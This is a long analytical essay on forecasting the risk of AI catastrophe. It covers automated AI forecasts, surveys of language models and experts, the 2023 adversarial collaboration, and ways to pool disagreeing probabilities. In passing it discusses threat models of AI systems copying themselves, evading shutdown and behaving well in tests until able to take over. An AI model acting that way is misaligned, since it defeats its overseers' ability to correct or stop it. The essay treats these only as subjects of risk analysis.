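Panels are slow and expensive, and their members get tired. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, in which AI models make the forecasts. It uses four of the most capable models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI ability. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the institute publishes the median of the four forecasts and repeats the exercise every week.

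AIRO defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of the world's population with AI as the proximate cause. The expert panel and the 2022 tournament used similar definitions, so the forecasts can stand side by side:

| Who forecast an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
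| Expert panel, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models gave about three times the experts' unconditional probability for 2050. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since the experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July and the models answered after it. The four models' estimates also varied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, for 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. A median of four estimates can change a lot when the institute replaces one model with a newer one, so a rise on the dashboard doesn't necessarily mean that the world has become more dangerous.

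AIRO put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 12 months at 0.01%. In November, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%. A takeover might not kill that many people, but even if only one takeover in ten did, his figure would imply a 1% chance of such a catastrophe, a hundred times AIRO's. Different definitions probably don't explain a gap that large. Either he or the models must be badly wrong about the coming year, though a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against him.

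### How well AI models forecast

The reason to take AIRO seriously is the models' record on other questions. The institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are about regularly published data, such as share prices or economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and cover all sorts of events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead in October 2025. By July 2026 the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

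The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists some weaknesses of that result. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, on different questions from today's, so the institute estimates how they would do now, and the estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this argument, but its description of the test is easy to check.

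Good Judgment also suspects the models of copying market prices. On market questions the models can see the current price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, followed those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with the prices they had been shown. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price, and neither any entrant nor the superforecasters' median had reliably beaten it. Parity between models and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mainly mean that both can recognize a good price, and there is no well-informed price to copy for the survival of humanity.

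Live contests avoid the problem of the old baseline, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on its leaderboard. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes AI as now close to human performance but compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

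These results are good evidence that the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters over weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy on questions about 2050. AI systems do well partly because they can find historical frequencies and work through large amounts of data far faster than a person can, but neither ability helps much with an event that has never happened. Superforecasters' record also comes from short-range questions, so it has the same limitation.

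Good forecasters, both human and AI, also seem to do worse than usual when the subject is AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some of the experts he consulted disagree that there is a problem. For example, early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. The institute announced parity that July. If the models behind AIRO also underestimate AI progress, their estimates of catastrophe are probably too low as well, because the expert panel thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress does.

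AI models are also weak on conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

This matters for AIRO, which asks such questions. The institute had each model predict the highest score on the Epoch index in March 2027, then assume the score would be at the 75th percentile of its forecast. Under that assumption, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Even if that answer were accurate, it wouldn't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by the same factor. A high score might be a sign that companies had cut corners on safety to reach it, and cutting those corners could be what makes a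 catastrophe more likely.

### One question, 241 language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, word for word (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk asked each model five times, without web access, and averaged its answers. The median across models was 10.0%, and 90% of the models averaged between 3.5% and 15.8%.

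Three groups of people have now answered the same question, or nearly the same one:

| Who answered | When | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% | 18% |
| Harvard audience, assuming unimpeded development | March 2026, before the talk | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Language models | November 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The models' 10% is higher than AIRO's 0.47% mainly because the two figures cover different periods. AIRO's lower figure is for a catastrophe by 2030, while Kauk's question sets no time limit. AIRO's figure for 2100 is 12.3%, slightly higher than the models' 10%.

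The two questions also cover different outcomes, and the differences partly cancel out. A war caused by AI that killed a billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would count under AIRO's question but not Kauk's. Kauk's question, unlike AIRO's, would count a permanent AI takeover that let everyone live. Only extinction and similar disasters count under both. Somebody who thinks a peaceful loss of control is the most likely bad outcome should therefore give a higher answer to Kauk's question, while somebody who mainly fears AI-designed pandemics should give a higher answer to AIRO's. The answers from the models in Kauk's study were closer to the first view, with 88% naming loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

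The two projects also used different methods. AIRO's four models are among the strongest available and do research before they answer, whereas Kauk's 241 include many cheap and older ones that answered from memory. In his data the more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive. The higher estimates may not reflect a better understanding of AI, since price is only a rough measure of ability and more capable models may have absorbed more of the writing about AI risk. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best guess but raised the upper end of its range.

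The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among independent experts, because language models learn from much the same human writing, including the AI Impacts surveys and many articles about them. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, and this training could probably move a model's answer up or down without the company intending it. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, which might reflect differences in the text or the training.

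Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still answer 10%. Until somebody does this, the 241 answers should count for far fewer than 241 opinions. AIRO's models may have a similar problem, because they can find the expert panel's forecasts on the web while doing their research. Averaging the experts' estimates with the models' could therefore count some of the experts twice.

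## Combining estimates that disagree

Before averaging answers like these, a forecaster needs to know why they differ. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements into those over definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Averaging makes sense only when the disagreement is factual or causal. If one person's definition of doom includes a takeover that everyone survives and another's doesn't, the average of their numbers doesn't estimate the probability of doom under either definition.

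Modest disagreements about the steps can also multiply into a huge one, as in Carlsmith's calculation. Suppose a catastrophe requires that AI far surpasses humans within the century, that it develops dangerous goals, that it can kill nearly everyone, and that society fails to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, gets a 20% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each step 19% gets 0.13%, about 150 times less. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that these steps were the main points of disagreement between two groups whose estimates were about that far apart.

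### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

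Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics did background reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 and would mostly be known by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

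The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy intact wouldn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

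At the end, even the least worried of the concerned participants gave a higher estimate than the most worried skeptic. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI, which they could have followed in the news without joining the study. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously.

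Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because each group could list the other's main arguments, with one notable exception. The concerned group's list began with the argument, also made by Nate Soares, that survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics left this argument out when they summarized the concerned position.

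Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their own collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence about whether people with less settled views would converge.

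### What would change their minds

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was about dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

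| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if there is a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if there isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if evaluators found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. Assuming a 22% chance of a finding, a compromise between their forecasts, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, so learning the answer should remove about one point of the disagreement. The study's own logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

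Most of the expected agreement between Blake and Yael comes from Yael becoming less worried if 2030 arrives without such a finding, not from the two meeting halfway. A low estimate also limits how far someone can expect to raise it. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The median skeptic gave the METR finding only a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes their 1% chance of the METR finding look too low, although getting past controls in a test is only part of what the question requires.

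For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would change their estimates most if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction rose to at least 5%. The concerned group would change theirs most if three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, Soares and Neel Nanda, halved their estimates. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Christiano has since become more alarmed, but by their own account most of the skeptics wouldn't change their estimates in response to that either.

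Some popular topics turned out not to matter to either group. The median member of each would not change their estimate if they learned that the US economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

### The next thousand years

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

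The skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks may keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars, and AI may be slow to master physical work. People may also choose not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10:

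| When | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

The totals are close, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. But nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 3000, so this agreement is weak evidence about the distant future. The first row is more useful. The groups' estimates for this century differ by a factor of 167 for the narrow outcome, but by a factor of less than five for the broader set. Most of the disagreement about the narrow outcome is therefore about whether AI would wipe out humanity or come very close. The groups still differ by a factor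 of 32 on the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, which the median skeptic put at 1% and the median concerned participant at 32%.

### Who has to prove what

The two groups' forecasts had different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction would need strong evidence. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, so they thought survival alongside much more capable AI needed explaining. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the skeptics did.

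Another commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this trust follows from the position itself. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so skeptics can point to the record, while people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it would happen. Someone replied that this doesn't make the explanations any better. They argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if an argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it is weak.

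The reply is a fair warning, but it overstates how much the historical record supports the skeptics. They too are predicting a break with the past, since they give a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. No precedent shows what happens after that, so someone who expects things to go well also needs an argument.

### Three ways to pool

Five figures from the surveys and events already described can show how pooling works: 0.38% from superforecasters, 3% from the experts in the same tournament, 5% from AI researchers in 2023, 25% from the security summit, and 50% from the middle of the Harvard audience's typical range. The groups answered different questions, so the pooled results are not estimates of anything.

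The mean is 16.7% and the median is 5%. Converted to odds, the five estimates are 0.0038, 0.031, 0.053, 0.33 and 1. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.073, which corresponds to a probability of 0.073/1.073, or 6.8%.

Changing one figure at a time shows what each method responds to:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 5% | 6.8% |
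| 0.38% becomes 0.0038% | 16.6% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 5% becomes 10% | 17.7% | 10% | 7.8% |
| 50% becomes 99.99% | 26.7% | 5% | 31.5% |

The mean accounts for the possibility that an alarmed minority is right, just as the ferry passenger had to allow for the dangerous ferry. The same reasoning applies to an example in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, in which one expert gives 1% and another 10%. A listener who thinks each is equally likely to be right should settle on 5.5%. But differences between low estimates barely affect the mean, even when one is a hundred times lower than another. In the worked set, 90% of the total comes from the summit and the Harvard audience, so the result depends mainly on how many worried groups the forecaster included.

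Extreme answers have little effect on the median, which is useful when some respondents have misread the question or want to make a point. But the median also doesn't reflect how extreme the other respondents' answers are. The two highest of the five groups' estimates could rise to 99% without changing it.

The geometric mean of odds treats both ends of the scale alike, so odds of 1 to 99 and 99 to 1 average to even odds. It is also consistent with Bayes' rule. If all five groups see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the pooled estimate becomes 12.7% whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 24.6% and pooling first gives 28.6%. The weakness of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to very low figures, which produced the essay contest's 1.6%. Adding Jensen Huang's 0% to the set would bring the result to zero.

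The geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median and the mean on about 850 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But the comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it is little help in deciding how to treat an estimate of 0.0001%.

The choice should depend on why people disagree. If they have seen different evidence about the same risk, the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default. If they hold incompatible views of how the world works, and one of those views is roughly right, the mean is better. The adversarial collaboration looks more like the second case, since the participants had months to share their evidence and still disagreed about how the world works. I would therefore use the mean for AI risk, provided the forecaster has thought about whom to include and how much weight to give each person.

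### Experts or superforecasters

Pooling the collaboration's final medians, 0.12% and 20%, gives a mean of about 10% with equal weights. Giving the skeptics three-quarters of the weight brings it down to 5%, and giving them nine-tenths brings it down to 2.1%. To get below 1%, a forecaster would have to give the skeptics more than 95% of the weight. (The geometric mean of odds is 1.7% with equal weights.)

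Experts deserve weight because they know how AI systems work and what developers have tried, but some of their agreement reflects who chose to join the field, as at the security summit. One commenter on the collaboration also saw a difference in motives, since AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

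Superforecasters have track records that most experts lack, but those records cover short-range questions. Predicting little change often works over a year or two, but the habit may serve them badly on a question about AI over 75 years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years.

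Neither group's record justifies ignoring the other group, and I would start from equal weights. Weighting people separately on each part of the question also helps. A forecaster could rely more on alignment researchers for how hard it is to control an AI's goals, and more on superforecasters for how governments respond to warnings. Several of the concerned participants had strong public forecasting records, so they belong in both groups.

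### Moving towards people who disagree

A person with her own estimate has to decide how far to revise it when equally informed people disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a relevant theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be identical. "Common knowledge" means that both people know these things, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. The theorem doesn't require them to share their evidence.

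Real people rarely meet these conditions, and sharing the same priors is the hardest one. The skeptics and the concerned group knew each other's estimates well enough but had different priors about how fast the world changes. The theorem doesn't determine whose prior is better, but it does mean that someone who refuses to change their estimate should be able to say what the other person got wrong, such as a bad prior or a mistake in reasoning.

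A skeptic must be very confident to keep her estimate low. If she thinks there is a chance *w* that the concerned group's 20% is the right estimate, her own should be at least *w* × 20%. If she stays at 0.12%, she is therefore giving the concerned group's view at most a 0.6% chance of being right, which is very little after spending 80 hours trying to understand them. A concerned participant who thinks the skeptics are as likely to be right as his own side should drop from 20% to about 10%.

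Doubt about who is right therefore multiplies the skeptic's estimate by more than 80 but only halves the concerned participant's. The skeptic should move only towards people she has independent reasons to consider about as well informed and careful as herself, which probably includes many of the concerned participants. She would have no such reason to move towards a stranger with an alarming theory about alien invasion, so that theory shouldn't raise her estimate.

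### Copied opinions

Averaging many opinions works because their errors partly cancel out, and errors that people share don't cancel. If the errors of any two of *n* opinions have a correlation of *r*, the average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. If the errors of Kauk's 241 language models had a correlation of 0.5, for example, their answers would be worth about two independent opinions. At 0.1 they would be worth about ten.

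People copy one another too. The participants in the collaboration said they would follow their own peers, so 11 people from one circle are probably worth far fewer than 11 independent opinions. A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving each circle, rather than each person, one vote, and by asking people what they thought before they heard anyone else's view. Somebody who has already moved from 2% to 8% out of respect for the experts should contribute the 2% to a pool that includes those experts, because the 8% would count the experts twice.

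### What to report

A pooled figure alone hides most of what a reader needs. If everyone in a group says 10%, the mean is the same as when half say almost nothing and half say 20%, but only in the second case would finding out who is right change the estimate much. A forecaster should therefore give the pooled figure with its method and weights, the spread of the answers, and the belief that would move the figure most. For the collaboration, that might read:

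The average of the two groups' median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, weighting each group equally, is 10%. Individual estimates range from 0.0001% to 55%. The 10% figure depends most on when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expects around 2045 and the skeptics around 2450.

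## Turning confidence in capable people into a probability

A reader may feel that a pooled estimate of 10% must be too high because so many capable people are working on the problem. A sensible argument supports this feeling. AI companies know about the danger before superintelligence exists and have plenty of money to spend on it. More talented people keep joining the effort. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. The people who build the systems would die with everyone else if they failed, so they have a strong reason to succeed. Societies have also fixed many dangerous problems once they took them seriously.

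Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) calls the heads of the leading AI companies "very bright people" who understand how dangerous the moment is, and says AI will probably be fine if they slow down. It cites Dario Amodei, who had just called for slower progress and promised independent examiners permanent access to all of Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called the examiners a great idea. The Deep Dish's *ai doom* describes a similar feeling that lasted for years. The blogger couldn't personally contribute much, but was glad that "a bunch of smart technical people were working on it".

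### The feeling as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far this should move an estimate. The forecaster asks how often capable people would be at work in cases that end well, and how often in cases that end badly. Suppose the answers are 95% and 85%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1.12

That moves a 50% estimate of a good transition from even odds to 1.12 to 1, or 53%.

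The ratio is small because capable people would probably be at work before a disaster too. Only a company with very able staff could build superintelligence, and some of those staff would worry about safety. Raising the 95% wouldn't change the estimate much. Even if capable people were at work in every case that ended well, the ratio would be 1/0.85, or 1.18, and the estimate only 54%. To get from 50% to 75%, a forecaster needs a ratio of 3, so she would have to believe that capable people are missing from at least two-thirds of the cases that end badly.

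The absence of capable people working on the problem would be much stronger evidence. With the same invented numbers, nobody capable is at work in 5% of good cases and 15% of bad ones, so learning this would cut the estimate from 50% to 25%. Someone who feels it would be terrible if nobody were working on the problem is therefore right, but can still get very little reassurance from learning that people are.

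The ratio could even be below 1. A crowd of specialists around a hospital bed means the patient is getting good care, but it also suggests that the patient is very ill. Similarly, if greater danger from AI attracts more talented people, then Tsimerman's change of career is partly evidence that the danger is greater.

Christiano's 2023 estimates of the chance of AI takeover, 15% with the efforts he expected and about 50% with none, imply that those efforts remove most of the risk. But the 15% already includes them, so the fact that people are trying isn't a reason to lower it again. The same goes for the survey answers and expert forecasts, since the respondents knew that AI companies employ safety researchers. A base rate from past inventions doesn't include anything specific to AI, but capable people worked on most of those inventions too, so only an unusually good effort would justify adjusting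 it.

### What would make the ratio large

A fact is strong evidence for a good transition only if it would be rare in cases that end badly. More specific facts about the effort do better on this test than the presence of talent. The percentages here are again only illustrations:

| Fact | If things end well | If things end badly | Ratio | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people are at work | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
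| They can stop a release, and have done so at real cost | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| One safety method has kept working through several much more capable generations of AI | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Every leading developer uses such a method, and outsiders check | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |

Multiplying all four ratios would raise 50% to about 99%, which is far too high because the facts overlap. Developers can't all be using a method that works unless somebody has found one, and the people who found it were probably capable. Each ratio after the first has to be calculated for the new fact *given* the facts already counted, which would usually make it smaller.

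Making a promise is also weaker evidence than keeping it. Amodei's commitment to examiners is some evidence that Anthropic will accept outside checks, but TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that the company had refused to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. A forecaster who counts the commitment should also count the refusal.

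### What the feeling takes for granted

Going from "capable people are working on it" to "it will probably be fine" requires several further beliefs, which people seldom state:

- Enough people are working on the problem, compared with the number making AI more capable.
- They have the right skills. Someone can be brilliant at building AI and poor at imagining how it could go wrong.
- They have authority over the decisions that matter, or the people with authority listen to them.
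- The problem is solvable in the time left. More talent can't always shorten the work, and nobody knows how long the work will take.
- Mistakes show up before an irreversible step, so that people can correct them.
- Every leading developer adopts the solution. A safe system at one company doesn't protect anyone from an unsafe one at another.

A forecaster could give each of these beliefs a probability and multiply them, as Joseph Carlsmith did with his premises. The product would be a fair estimate of the chance that the effort works as people imagine, but it would underestimate the chance of a good transition, because things might turn out well even if one of the beliefs is false. For example, if the problem is easy, a small and badly organised effort might be enough.

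### Three past efforts

The year-2000 date fault is the clearest success. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers knew the exact deadline years ahead. The repairs were tedious but ordinary, and anyone could test them by setting a computer's clock forward. Organisations worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and little went seriously wrong. But a good outcome after a large effort doesn't show how much the effort contributed. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, and people still argue about how much of the spending was necessary.

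The ozone treaty came after a longer struggle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first called for cutting the main gases by about half, and governments tightened it as more evidence came in. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A few large companies made most of the gases, and they could develop substitutes. The damage was also slow and mostly reversible, so a treaty could still work 13 years after the first warning.

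The Space Shuttle programme had some of the best engineers in the world, and the Challenger still broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

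Part of the managers' reasoning, which closely resembles the feeling about AI, was to infer how likely success was from how much it mattered. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

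The managers also treated warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

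NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two, the Challenger and, in 2003, the Columbia. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of exactly two losses is about 24%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance is about one in a million. The record is therefore roughly 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers', though the comparison is a little rough because NASA changed the shuttle after the first accident. *Feynman’s Challenger appendix*, a post on a personal blog, describes the same pattern in the loss of the Columbia. Engineers saw that foam falling off during launch was a serious problem, and managers dismissed both the evidence and the engineers' expertise.

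| Assumption | Year-2000 fault | Ozone layer | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right skills | Yes, ordinary programming | Yes | Yes, among the engineers |
| Authority | Yes, once managers paid for repairs | Yes, through national laws and the treaty | No |
| Solvable in the time left | Yes | Yes, with substitutes | Yes, if NASA had stopped flying to redesign the joint |
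| Feedback before the irreversible step | Yes, by testing | Yes, from measurements | Yes, but managers misread it |
| Adoption by everyone who matters | Mostly, and those who lagged chiefly hurt themselves | Eventually | One agency made the decision |

Challenger met most of the conditions and failed anyway, because the people who understood the danger couldn't stop the launch. The last two rows show where superintelligence differs most from the two successes. Programmers could test their systems for the year 2000 in advance, and the ozone layer thinned slowly enough for scientists to watch, but a misaligned AI might behave well in every test until it is able to take over. One reckless developer of superintelligence could also harm everyone, whereas a company that forgot to fix how its software handled dates mostly harmed itself and its customers.

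Three famous cases don't establish how often such efforts succeed. Climate change has had far more scientists, money and public attention than the ozone layer did, and greenhouse gas emissions remain high. The claim that "societies usually fix dangers they take seriously" is also hard to test, because when a society fails, people tend to say it never took the danger seriously.

### When to trust a gut feeling

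The feeling might still deserve weight if it came from experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when intuition is reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professional judgment goes wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose judgment works. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed. They concluded that people can trust an intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person notices predict what happens, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

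Fire company commanders meet both conditions. They usually consider only one plan, which they recognise from more than a decade of real and simulated fires, and run through it in their heads before acting. Some nurses in newborn intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, though at first they can't explain how. Collins, in *Expertise*, adds that chess and poker are suitable environments and the stock market is not, since prices already reflect most of what the public knows.

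How sure someone feels is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away.

Nobody has practised handling a transition to superintelligence, so the optimist's feeling fails the second condition and probably the first. The feeling may come from fields such as aviation and medicine, where people have learned from many accidents. That experience is a reasonable basis for expecting people to fix faults in today's AI systems, but it is weak evidence that they would manage a danger that might allow only one serious mistake.

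The pessimist's feeling fails in the same way, since Evan Hubinger and Nate Soares have not seen a takeover either. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the press for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best about its dangers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, thinks most worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. Both objections apply just as well to reassurance from insiders. A reader who rejects an AI researcher's 10% estimate of catastrophe because he knows no virology should also reject another researcher's 0.1% if it rests on her talent for building models.

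A person's experience may qualify them to make only part of a judgment. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, signed a letter calling the development of AI an emergency, and the number of signatories later rose to almost 200, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. The letter describes AI as working at the level of top mathematicians in many parts of the subject. Mathematicians are good judges of that because they can check the proofs. The letter also calls comparable strength in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents "highly likely", which the signatories have no special practice in judging. There is separate evidence for cybersecurity, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but developing a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, and skill at proofs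 is weak evidence of skill in the laboratory.

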